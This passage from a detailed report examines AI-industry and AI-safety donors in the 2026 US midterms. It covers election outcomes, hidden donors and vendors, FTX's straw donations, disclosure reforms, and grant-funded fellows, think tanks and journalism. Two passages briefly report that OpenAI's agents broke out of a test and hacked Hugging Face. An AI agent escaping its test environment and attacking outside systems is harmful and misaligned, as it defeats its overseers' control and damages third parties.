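The spring primaries went better for Leading the Future. Its candidates had won four of the five contests settled by the time of Transformer's early list, and a sixth had gone to a runoff. One of the winners was Melissa Bean, a former member of Congress from Illinois. But Axios reported that an AIPAC-aligned group had spent $9.8 million on Bean and one other House candidate in the state, so it's impossible to say what Leading the Future added.

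Among newer groups, all six candidates that Tomorrow Together opposed lost, as did all five that Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election. Both groups opposed Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 defeats involved ten candidates. Gage warns against reading much into these results, since most of the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

### Tide, data centres or backlash

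The simplest explanation for most of the November results is that Democrats did very well across the country. According to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026), they won both chambers of Congress and flipped at least seven Senate seats. One was in Kansas, where the party had not won a Senate race since 1932.

Sherrod Brown narrowly lost his Ohio Senate race in 2024 after Fairshake spent about $40 million on it. In 2026 crypto groups spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate, and he won. The national mood had changed between the two races. Brown also faced a different opponent and a smaller midterm electorate, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it counts heavily against the idea that the money settled either race.

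A national tide cannot explain primaries, though, or Gomez's defeat. Nor does it explain why voters turned against Republicans, and anger about AI may have been part of the reason. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped Democrats in key races. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against tech companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Republicans were more exposed to such attacks because Trump had tied his economic programme to the industry. Newsweek scored members of Congress from one for AI sceptics to five for boosters. On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

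The clearest evidence of public anger at the tech industry comes from local ballot measures, which did not involve a candidate or party. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 measures. The issue was already contentious in these places, so the country as a whole is probably less united, but that seems unlikely to fully explain such a lopsided result. Landymore (2026), in *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them*, criticises industry insiders who insist that the election was not a verdict on them.

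For congressional races the evidence is weaker. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that a larger share said the same of other issues, including corruption and the cost of living. Hiscott and Hendrycks work for the Center for AI Safety, which would benefit if people believed voters had demanded regulation, but they call AI's effect on the results unclear. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a tech industry group, told Fortune after the New York primary that he was not convinced AI was a top priority for voters.

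AI-safety donors should be careful about claiming these results as their own. "We showed our might," Carson said after the election. But much of the voters' anger was about jobs and data centres in their neighbourhoods, and a voter who wants to stop a building project may have no view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Where donors and angry voters backed the same side, the voters would probably have been angry without the donors' money.

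The spending itself may also have cost candidates votes. Guardrails Alliance has said that its goal is to make AI money "politically toxic", and Andrews tried to do this with the nickname for Graham. Leading the Future's caution in the autumn fits this account. By late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, and Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised the data-centre boom. Leading the Future may also have held back because a PAC that wants allies in Congress can win them cheaply in safe seats.

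If voters punished AI money as such, candidates who accepted its help should have done worse than similar candidates who didn't. Foushee, Rutinel and Wiener all won with millions of dollars from AI-safety donors, and crypto's $13.5 million in Nebraska did not cause Ricketts to lose. White thinks the November results settled whether the industry's spring losses came from a voter backlash or just from opposing strong candidates. But November was also a Democratic wave, and Republicans would have been in danger of losing most of the races she can cite anyway.

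The Manhattan primary took place before that tide, among Democrats only, and both camps tried to turn the other's money into a liability. Bores made an issue of Leading the Future's attacks, telling voters that AI "megadonors" had pledged $10 million to stop him. But the money that Public First and its allies spent defending him gave his opponents a reply. Schlossberg told him at a debate that he was caught in "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", and other rivals called him a pawn.

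## Whether voters could see who was paying

When Jack Schlossberg called the Manhattan primary a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic, voters could see on the FEC's website that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a major funder of the attacks on Alex Bores. They could not yet see there that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given $1 million to the other side. Most of the money behind Public First's advertisements for Bores came from a nonprofit that does not name its donors. None of this was clearly illegal, unlike the FTX donations of 2022, which remain the donor network's worst failure to show voters who was paying.

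### FTX's straw donors

In the 2022 elections, Sam Bankman-Fried looked like a Democratic donor and his colleague Ryan Salame looked like a Republican one. Salame gave more than $20 million, mostly to help Republicans. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, gave about $8 million to Democrats and liberal causes. Much of this money came from Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and Salame admitted that transfers to him were recorded as loans he did not expect to repay. Prosecutors counted more than 300 illegal donations, made either in a straw donor's name or with company money.

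Voters could look up the date, the amount and the name of a real person for each gift, so the records looked complete, but they did not show that one man was funding both parties, partly with FTX customers' money. This came out only after FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, three days after the midterms. Singh had also given $1 million to Protect Our Future, the committee that backed Carrick Flynn, and its filings cannot show whether that money was his own.

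Singh and Salame both pleaded guilty to conspiring to make illegal donations and to other crimes, Singh in February 2023 and Salame that September. A judge sentenced Salame to seven and a half years in prison. Singh, who testified against Bankman-Fried, avoided prison. Prosecutors dropped the campaign-finance charge against Bankman-Fried because the Bahamas, which had extradited him, had not agreed to it. They argued instead that he had spent customers' money on political donations, among other things, and put the donations at more than $100 million. No jury has therefore decided whether Bankman-Fried himself broke campaign-finance law.

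Bankman-Fried also later admitted that he had probably given Republicans tens of millions of dollars through dark-money channels, according to Schwartz (2024), in *Crypto has become one of the most powerful forces in political donations*. These gifts would have been legal if the money was his own. The admission is hard to check, and the total may include money that Salame gave under his own name.

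In February 2023 FTX's new managers wrote to politicians and committees that had received donations, asking for the money back by the end of the month and threatening to sue. They had already warned that giving an equal sum to charity, as some politicians had done, would not settle the claim. By May 2024 they had a plan to pay nearly all creditors about 118% of what they were owed, largely from assets other than the donations. Repayment could make up for the customers' losses, but it came too late to help anyone who had voted in 2022.

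### Names that came out after the vote

Flynn appeared to gain a second outside supporter late in the Oregon primary. Justice Unites Us, a super PAC that said it wanted to mobilise Asian American voters, registered on 22 March 2022 and reported no income or spending for the first quarter. On 5 April it spent $846,581 on canvassing for Flynn, according to *Crypto Corruption*, MacKenzie's critical commentary on the race. Ten days later it changed its reporting schedule so that it would not have to name its donors until after the 17 May primary. Committees can do this by switching from quarterly to monthly reports, which exempts them from the special report due just before a primary.

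The later report revealed that all the money had come from Protect Our Future. MacKenzie could not explain the secrecy, which is puzzling because Oregon's newspapers had already identified Bankman-Fried as Flynn's main backer. Flynn appeared to have the support of an independent community group, but that support came from the same billionaire under another name.

Changing the schedule was legal, and groups with different aims have used the same schedule. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes Lead Left, a super PAC that spent more than $2.4 million on Democratic primaries in 2026 and timed its reports to hide its donors until after the votes. Press reports suggested that Republicans were funding it to help Democrats they expected to beat in November. In Axios's *GOP sparks fury with apparent meddling in Democratic primaries*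 (2026), Representative Johnny Olszewski, a Democrat, said that both parties do this.

AI-safety donors also benefited from the disclosure schedule, though there is no sign that they planned it. Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC on 4 May 2026. The public learned of it from filings released on 15 July, 22 days after the Manhattan primary, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Five other Anthropic employees gave the same committee $2.15 million between 8 and 22 June, according to Citation Needed's list. Public First sent about $4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spent most of its money on Bores.

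Manhattan voters therefore could not find out about the $3.15 million from six people at Anthropic until after they had voted. Leading the Future's largest donors, however, had given their $75 million by the end of March, so their names were public two months before the primary.

### Public First Action's unnamed donors

A voter who wants to know who paid for an advertisement can look up the sponsor's donors, and then the donors of any group on that list. The results differ widely:

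| Sponsor of the advertisement | Main donor it reports | Who funds that donor |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Unites Us (2022) | Protect Our Future | Mostly Bankman-Fried |
| Think Big | Leading the Future, $20 million | Mostly Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans |
| American Mission | Leading the Future, $20 million | The same people |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First Action, $15.4 million | Unknown |
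| Defending Our Values | Public First Action, $7.9 million | Unknown |

The 2026 amounts come from Koltai (2026), *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Public First Action also gave $1 million to the lead super PAC, bringing the total to $24.3 million. In April 2026 Transformer put the figure at "at least $5.5m". It reasoned that all of this money must have come from people who had chosen not to be named, because Anthropic, the nonprofit's only publicly known donor, had barred the use of its gift for elections.

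According to Citation Needed's dated list, the nonprofit Public First Action sent its first $50,000 to a super PAC on Christmas Eve 2025, then made six transfers worth $5.5 million between 17 and 24 February. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee in North Carolina's 3 March primary. The February transfers did not appear in public filings until mid-April, and even then voters could find only the nonprofit's name.

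About three-quarters of the money Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised by 30 September came directly from the nonprofit. If the same share of its $13.2 million in spending on Bores came from the nonprofit, unnamed donors paid for nearly $10 million of it. The true share could be higher or lower, because the committee raised some of its money after the primary.

The arrangement is legal unless donors earmarked their gifts for the super PACs, Craig Holman, a lobbyist for Public Citizen, said in the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*, but he added that the FEC tends to "look the other way". *FEC should investigate Alaska nonprofit and super PAC’s apparent straw donor scheme* (2026), from the ethics watchdog CREW, alleges that an obscure nonprofit served as a front for somebody else's millions. A similar complaint against Public First Action would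 be much weaker, because the group lobbies, runs educational campaigns and has a public leadership. But outsiders cannot see what its donors told it, so they cannot confirm that nobody earmarked a gift.

### Anthropic's two gifts

Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million in two gifts, though some sources report only $20 million. It announced the first gift, of $20 million, on 12 February (Anthropic, 2026) and the second on 21 July, "bringing our total support to $40 million" (Anthropic, 2026). Axios correctly reported only one gift on 30 June, but Citation Needed's tracker has not added the second.

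The restriction caused more confusion. Anthropic did not mention it in the February announcement, and that day a headline read *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The company disclosed the restriction in April, after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political donations by federal contractors. Anthropic had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. Its spokesperson mentioned only federal elections in April, but in July the company announced that the restriction covers both gifts and extends to state and local races.

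Many people still believed the company was funding campaigns. On 17 June, two months after the restriction became public and six days before the primary, *Fortune* ran the report by Brown and colleagues under a headline saying Anthropic had spent $10 million to rescue Bores. Citation Needed's tracker still lists Anthropic as the super PACs' main funder. In this case, poor disclosure made the company look more involved in elections than it was, while the actual donors went unnoticed.

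The restricted gift can still increase election spending, because it can pay for work that the nonprofit would otherwise fund with unrestricted money. Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million from donors who set no conditions, and it keeps election spending below half its total, as lawyers usually advise. It can put just under $10 million into elections and must spend the rest on work such as lobbying and public education. A company then gives the nonprofit $20 million that can't be used for elections. This raises its total budget to $40 million and its election limit to just under $20 million. If the nonprofit spends the company's money on education, it can give nearly all of its unrestricted money to super PACs, doubling its election spending without putting any of the company's money into a campaign.

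The effect was probably smaller for Public First Action. If its June fundraising claim was accurate, it had raised at least $100 million by late July, about $60 million of it from donors other than Anthropic. Half of that $60 million is $30 million, so it could have sent $24.3 million to super PACs even without Anthropic's gifts. The gifts may still have paid for polling and education that other donors' money would otherwise have covered. The February transfers began five days after Anthropic announced its first gift, which fits this explanation, but the early March primaries explain the timing just as well. If the unnamed donors gave only because they wanted to help candidates, their money would have gone to elections anyway.

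Education is also hard to separate from campaigning. Public First Action ran advertisements saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call him about AI safeguards. These advertisements do not necessarily count as campaigning for tax purposes, because they never ask for a vote. A gift restricted to education could therefore lawfully pay for advertisements that many viewers would take as praise for a candidate. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic's money paid for the Gottheimer advertisements.

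### Leading the Future's vendors and affiliates

Leading the Future's super PACs report their donors, and voters can trace nearly all of the money to wealthy individuals. Transformer, which has good reason to prefer the AI-safety side, acknowledged that Leading the Future was more open about its donors than that side was. The complaint against Leading the Future is that it hides who it pays.

American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, has reported spending $17.4 million since December 2025 through Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big, its Democratic arm, has reported $21.3 million through Lantern Production Consultants. These figures come from Sledge's analysis, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Both companies are new and registered in Delaware, and together they received $38.7 million for services ranging from consulting to making advertisements.

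The Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC on 5 May, when the sums were smaller. By its count, Think Big had paid 96.8% of its spending to one company and American Mission had paid 94.4% to another. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that the two companies registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. The Center considers it inconceivable that the companies did all the work they were paid for themselves. It argues that a committee that pays a shell company must report the firms that were really paid.

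One possible motive is that political consultants usually work for a single party and might not want to be seen working for a network that helps both, or to be publicly associated with AI companies. Voters have less reason to care about a consultant's name than a donor's, but vendor records help expose coordination. If a super PAC and a candidate secretly share a consultant, the consultant can pass the candidate's plans to the super PAC, and outsiders would struggle to notice without the consultant's name.

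Leading the Future has called its tactics legal. The FEC had no quorum when it received the complaint and has not ruled on it. Its commissioners deadlocked on a similar complaint about the Trump campaign's 2020 payments to a media company. The Center is confident about the law, but it is uncertain whether the FEC will enforce it.

Leading the Future also accepted $100,000 from Perplex AI, an affiliate of the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity is a federal contractor and may not give to a super PAC, but Perplex AI is a legally separate entity. In earlier cases the FEC has looked at whether the affiliate is truly separate and has enough income of its own. The gift was public, unlike most of Public First Action's money. It could be used for elections, whereas Anthropic, which faced the same ban, barred its gifts from that use.

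Leading the Future also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which Transformer thought almost certainly had undisclosed donors. Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million, $50 million more than its main super PAC had reported by the end of March. Build American AI may have received some of the difference. As of April, Transformer had found no transfers from Build American AI to super PACs, so Public First Action was the only AI nonprofit known to be sending them anonymous money. Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit led by the Trump adviser Taylor Budowich, may also do this. It said it planned to spend $100 million, and Transformer expected it to create a super PAC.

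Even voters who trace the money may not learn what it is for. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's money funded an advertisement in Utah praising a Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and one in Texas calling a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also tailored their message to each party's voters, in advertisements supporting the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred in Texas. None of these four advertisements mentioned AI.

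### Dream NYC and the Bores campaign

Dream NYC, the small super PAC that spent $1.84 million supporting Bores, named its donors. By 31 March it had raised about $402,500, 97% of it from Daniel Ziegler of Anthropic and Dylan Mavrides of the trading firm Jane Street, according to Transformer's tracker. It reported its donors again on 11 June, twelve days before the primary, covering gifts up to 3 June. But by 10 June Dream NYC (2026) had reported spending about $1.67 million on Bores, roughly $460,000 more than it had raised by 3 June, so either it owed money or new donors had given too late to be disclosed before the primary.

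The more serious concern is that Dream NYC may have illegally coordinated with Bores's campaign. Transformer reported that their close ties led a government accountability group to raise this possibility. If the two did coordinate, Dream NYC gave the campaign more than 500 times the legal limit. Ties alone would not prove coordination, because a candidate's friends and former colleagues may lawfully run a super PAC if they do not plan its spending with the candidate. An investigator would look for messages about strategy, a shared consultant, or someone who had recently left the campaign with its plans. Nobody has published evidence of this kind.

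Matt West's 2022 complaint about Flynn's campaign footage raised the same question. Campaigns can legally post footage where super PACs can find it, so both cases may be better evidence of how weak the rule is than of whether anyone broke it.

### The case for anonymity

Public First Action has a general policy of not discussing its donors. Michael Cohen, who gave to its lead super PAC under his own name, told Transformer that using the nonprofit to conceal other people's gifts "seems pretty standard". The practice is common, and Leading the Future may be right that its vendor payments are legal, but neither point is a reason to keep this information from voters.

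A better defence is that named donors risk retaliation, a danger that led the Supreme Court to rule for the NAACP in 1958. In 2021 the Court extended the principle in Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta, striking down a California rule that made charities name their major donors to the state. AI-safety donors have some reason to worry. In September a White House memo named Amodei as a builder of the effective altruist network, although as head of Anthropic he would probably have been a target without the donation. A researcher who depends on federal grants might be easier to intimidate. Some defenders add that anonymity makes people judge an argument on its merits, and point out that the Federalist Papers appeared under a pseudonym.

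These arguments are weaker for election advertisements. The California case concerned donors to charities, and the Court has upheld disclosure for election spending because voters use the source of a message to decide how much to trust it. Voters also seem to care who is paying. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had help from an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance, which attacks such candidates, commissioned the poll, and people often overstate how much such facts affect their vote. Even so, the result gives every AI donor a reason to conceal their spending.

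Brockman's gifts were public, OpenAI staff objected, and he withdrew another $25 million. A defender of anonymity could say this kind of pressure drives people out of politics. But Brockman runs one of the world's most powerful companies, and his colleagues only criticised him. The case for secrecy is strongest for ordinary employees who give a few hundred dollars, and a disclosure law can protect them by applying only to large gifts.

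### Proposals for disclosure

The most direct reform is to make groups report the original source of their election money. Citizens Union (2026) described Arizona's version, which voters approved in 2022, in testimony on New York City's elections. Groups that spend heavily on campaign advertising must name the people behind gifts of more than $5,000, tracing the money through intermediaries back to "business income or an individual's personal monies". Before using a donor's money for campaign advertisements, a group must tell the donor and allow 21 days to refuse.

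A federal law similar to Arizona's, which covers only state and local campaigns, would have required Public First Action to name the large donors behind the $24.3 million. The DISCLOSE Act, first introduced in Congress in 2010, would require groups that spend on federal elections to name donors of $10,000 or more, and would trace transfers between groups. In 2022 the Senate split 49–49 on whether to take it up, short of the 60 votes needed.

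Opponents have challenged Arizona's law in state and federal courts, and a state appeals court rejected one of the challenges in 2024. They argue that the law discourages people from joining causes, imposes heavy record-keeping and may link donors to advertisements they never saw. Donors' right to refuse to have their money spent on elections answers much of the last objection, but it brings back the fungibility problem. A nonprofit could spend the money of donors who refused on education and everyone else's on elections, then name only the second group. Anthropic would not appear on such a list, even if its gifts had freed the money that paid for the advertisements.

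A smaller reform would reduce late disclosure. Super PACs could be covered by the 48-hour rule that already applies to large gifts to candidates in the closing weeks. In Manhattan this would have revealed nearly all of the $2.15 million that Anthropic's employees gave in June. It would have missed Amodei's gift, which came seven weeks before the vote, and probably the money behind Justice Unites Us, which the group had spent six weeks before Oregon's primary. Catching those would require super PACs to report large gifts quickly all year. They would struggle to call this too burdensome, because they already report their spending within a day or two.

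Public First Action could also act without a new law by raising its election money only through super PACs, as Leading the Future mostly does, and keeping the nonprofit for education and lobbying. Donors who wanted to remain anonymous could still pay for that work. But some might stop giving to elections, which would leave Public First with less money while its rivals could still use nonprofits.

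None of these reforms would have caught FTX's straw donors. Salame and Singh gave their names, employers and occupations, as the law requires, and a tracing rule would have relied on them to say whose money it was. The scheme came to light because FTX went bankrupt, which gave prosecutors and the company's new managers access to its bank records.

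## Whether the money shapes policy between elections

Most of the donor network's money does not go to campaigns, so the FEC has no record of it. In 2025 Coefficient Giving made 226 public grants for AI safety worth about $400 million, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants. That is about 15 times what Public First's super PACs spent in the whole 2026 cycle. Such money can go to the researchers who brief officials, the staff who draft their bills, the reporters they read and the lobbyists who visit them. The policy test is hard to apply to this work because none of it produces a vote count.

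### Think tanks, advocates and lobbyists

Coefficient lists its grants one by one but gives no total for AI policy. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Subtracting the 2025 figure from $400 million leaves about $243 million for everything else, including policy work and training programmes. If a fifth of that went to policy, it would be about $49 million in one year, nearly twice what Public First's super PACs spent in two years. The fifth is a guess, and the two totals may not cover the same grants.

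Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended $3 million over two years for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safeguards. Its grant database also lists $3 million over two years for ARI's charitable sister, the Center for Responsible Innovation; $636,000 for the Tony Blair Institute to publish papers, host roundtables and prepare briefings on AI; and $580,236 for Good Ancestors, which advocates in Australia for policies against catastrophic risks. These grants total $7.2 million, or $4.2 million if the ARI and Center for Responsible Innovation entries record the same grant. Coefficient's later *Request for Proposals* on AI governance offered most applicants between $200,000 and $2 million a year.

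Brad Carson leads Public First, whose super PACs back candidates on AI, and has also led ARI, a lobbying group on the same issue that Coefficient has supported. The grants could not lawfully have paid for the campaigns if they came from a foundation, but they helped build an organisation and a reputation that Carson brought with him. Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists ARI as a recipient of money from the grantmaker's political arm too, and that arm may pay for lobbying directly.

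Coefficient's record on housing is the best guide to what such grants can do. The Action Fund gave nearly $3 million to California YIMBY and $2 million to Open New York, which campaign to make it easier to build homes. Coefficient Giving describes itself as the earliest major funder of that movement and credits its grantees with a leading role in winning new housing laws in California and New York City. Funders have reason to overstate their successes, but a funder that takes credit for changing housing law can't easily claim that similar grants have no effect on AI law.

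The most direct link reporters have traced between an AI grant and a federal policy involves RAND, a research organisation that advises the government. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes grants to the centre as a way to give governments better advice. The centre's founding director, Jason Matheny, later joined the Biden White House and then became head of RAND, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

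Grants can also determine who supplies the evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, including Redwood Research, which, Stan reports, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Redwood's findings may be sound, and few other organisations could have done the work. Still, when legislators want an independent account of an AI accident, they will often be reading one from a group that Coefficient funds.

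AI companies have always outspent the safety groups on registered lobbying. In 2024 Meta spent about $24 million lobbying the federal government, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Lobbying disclosures don't cover think-tank papers, so they understate the donor network's size.

### Paid fellows in government

Congressional offices are short of staff who understand technology, and they can accept fellows whose salaries somebody else pays. Brendan Bordelon's Politico investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some worked for committees that were then considering AI rules. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress,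 Federal Agencies* (2023) complained that the story had received too little attention, perhaps because it named so many people with overlapping roles.

Horizon replied that it takes no positions on policy and that fellows answer to the offices where they work. Open Philanthropy defends such grants by saying they bring technical knowledge into government. Even if both are right, a programme can still influence policy through the people it chooses. In an account of its early AI grants, Open Philanthropy said it wanted to find people "with a passion for increasing the odds" that AI turns out well for everyone. It was describing scholarships and career advice, not Horizon, but a funder with that aim probably cares what fellows believe.

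Horizon has kept growing since. Tax filings compiled by Granted AI show $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. For 2024, Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, so the filings don't show who chose the gifts. The $7.5 million gift is listed under the purpose "health". Horizon's main funder was therefore harder for voters to trace in 2024 than in 2023.

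Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. That suggests the money has a lasting effect on who works in government, but it does not show what the fellows did there. Nobody seems to have investigated this by comparing the bills, hearings and votes of offices that took a fellow with those of similar offices that applied for one and got none.

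Others besides effective altruists use this method. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were funding AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026) advertised salaried one-year posts in federal offices and relocation help. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that Open Philanthropy has supported, trains people for similar careers. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, 74 people took its three-month fellowship that year, in London and, for the first time, in Washington.

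### Paying for journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters' salaries while they work in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, Time, the Guardian and NBC News. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* names Open Philanthropy and three other funders with ties to effective altruism, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. A New York Post article reposted by Awesome Capital (2026) notes that Tarbell calls its journalists impartial. Tani's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (2026) reported in October that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI-safety movement would fund more coverage of AI.

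The Examiner charges that Tarbell's fellows go on to write stories that amplify their funders' concerns. Many reporters without a fellowship write about the same dangers, so testing the charge requires comparing fellows with colleagues on the same desk. Editors choose what to print, but a newsroom given a free reporter who covers only AI will still run more AI stories than it otherwise would, and that may be enough to count as influence. Technology companies also fund newsrooms. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft offered up to $10 million in cash and credits to help local newspapers use AI tools, which gained them at least goodwill and customers.

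### What the charges of coordination and self-dealing document

A Stanford student publication made the strongest version of the charge that this money works as one campaign in October 2026. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) described "a premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-ordered slowdown. Several related events had fallen within a week that July. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the hack on 21 July. Two days later Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of another AI bill. On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

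Wang documents that people in these groups know one another and share funders. Page Hedley of Guidelight has had an account on the effective altruism forum since 2015, spoke at one of the movement's conferences and was a director at Longview Philanthropy. A colleague, Steven Adler, gave to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Encode AI's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Wang offers no message, draft or payment showing that anyone planned the campaign before the hack, or that a funder asked for it.

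Some of the links are also weaker than they look. Wang traces the PAC that Adler supported back to Anthropic, but Anthropic barred the use of its gifts in elections. He also writes that Lieu and Obernolte accepted donations from Anthropic, but companies may not give to federal candidates, and the rankings he cites combine gifts from a company's staff and its PAC. Adler's former employer, the Roots of Progress Institute, exists to promote technological progress, so it is an unlikely part of an effort to slow AI.

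The response was fast for an ordinary reason. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that advocates keep proposals ready for years and wait for an event that makes officials want one. Gun-control groups push prepared proposals after shootings, and gun-rights groups prepare for the same moment. Donors who fund this preparation have real influence on policy without needing a secret plan.

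The same dispute surrounds Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who quit Anthropic in September with a warning that more than 100 million people read within a day. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026), an AI entrepreneur, calls the resignation part of an orchestrated media strategy. He still thinks Coxon's fear is genuine, and Coxon did leave two months before his shares vested. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026), who runs a group critical of AI companies, replies that industry insiders and political groups are themselves promoting the accusations. Johnston concedes that many well-funded organisations are trying to publicise AI risk.

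People outside the network share its worry about AI, which a purely manufactured campaign would not explain. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Safety funders have supported university research for a decade, so academics are not wholly independent of them, but it seems very unlikely that this funding explains the views of half the field.

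A different complaint from the left is that the movement has become a way for its members to support one another. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that Coefficient made roughly $840 million in grants in 2025, with nearly $490 million going to long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health. Those amounts are about 58% and 18% of the total.

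The figures show which causes got the money, not whether the recipients were effective altruists. A university computer scientist with a safety grant may never have heard of the movement. A week after the article appeared, Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient and Good Ventures would give $4.5 billion to global health charities between 2026 and 2028. The $1 billion for 2026 is twice what the long-term category received in 2025. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient has also promised the net charitable portion of its future gains on AI shares.

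Jacobin's case is stronger if confined to AI. By the bulletin's estimates, Coefficient supplied nearly three-quarters of the money that specialist AI-safety funders gave in 2025. MATS, a training programme that Coefficient has backed since 2019, reports that over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security, some in government institutes. Berger mentions in his letter that his wife now works there. He also warns his staff against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". People in a field where one funder trains the researchers, employs some of the evaluators and pays the advocates can be sincere and still hear too little disagreement.

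### What research finds about money and policy

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the study that critics of big donors cite most. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a change in national policy, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They then estimated how much the outcome depended on the views of middle-income people, affluent people (those near the 90th percentile of income) and organised interest groups. The government adopted about 45% of changes when four in five affluent people were in favour, and 18% when one in five were. After controlling for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the study found that the views of middle-income people made almost no difference.

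Critics accept the data but dispute the conclusion. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the same questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and middle-income Americans 47%. When two groups nearly always want the same thing, researchers can't reliably tell whose wishes mattered. The affluent group in the study also had incomes of around $150,000, so the results are weak evidence about billionaires such as Moskovitz or Marc Andreessen.

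AI policy raises the same difficulty. Most Americans want stricter rules and so do the safety donors, so a law that both groups favour could reflect either the public's wishes or the donors' money.

There is better evidence that donors get access to officials. In 2013 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman helped a liberal group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees would be local donors, and told the rest that they would be local constituents. A member of Congress or chief of staff attended 12.5% of the time for donors and 2.4% for constituents. Those percentages represent about eight and three meetings, so the true size of the gap is uncertain. The experiment measured only access, and a meeting may not affect policy.

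Theda Skocpol and Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied rich donors who act together over many years. Their best-known case is the network around the conservative industrialists Charles and David Koch, which pooled donors' money to build permanent organisations, above all Americans for Prosperity, which had paid staff in most states. They found that the Koch network pulled Republican politicians towards its economic views and helped to block the expansion of Medicaid in some states. The Democracy Alliance, a group of liberal donors, spread its members' money over many organisations and achieved less.

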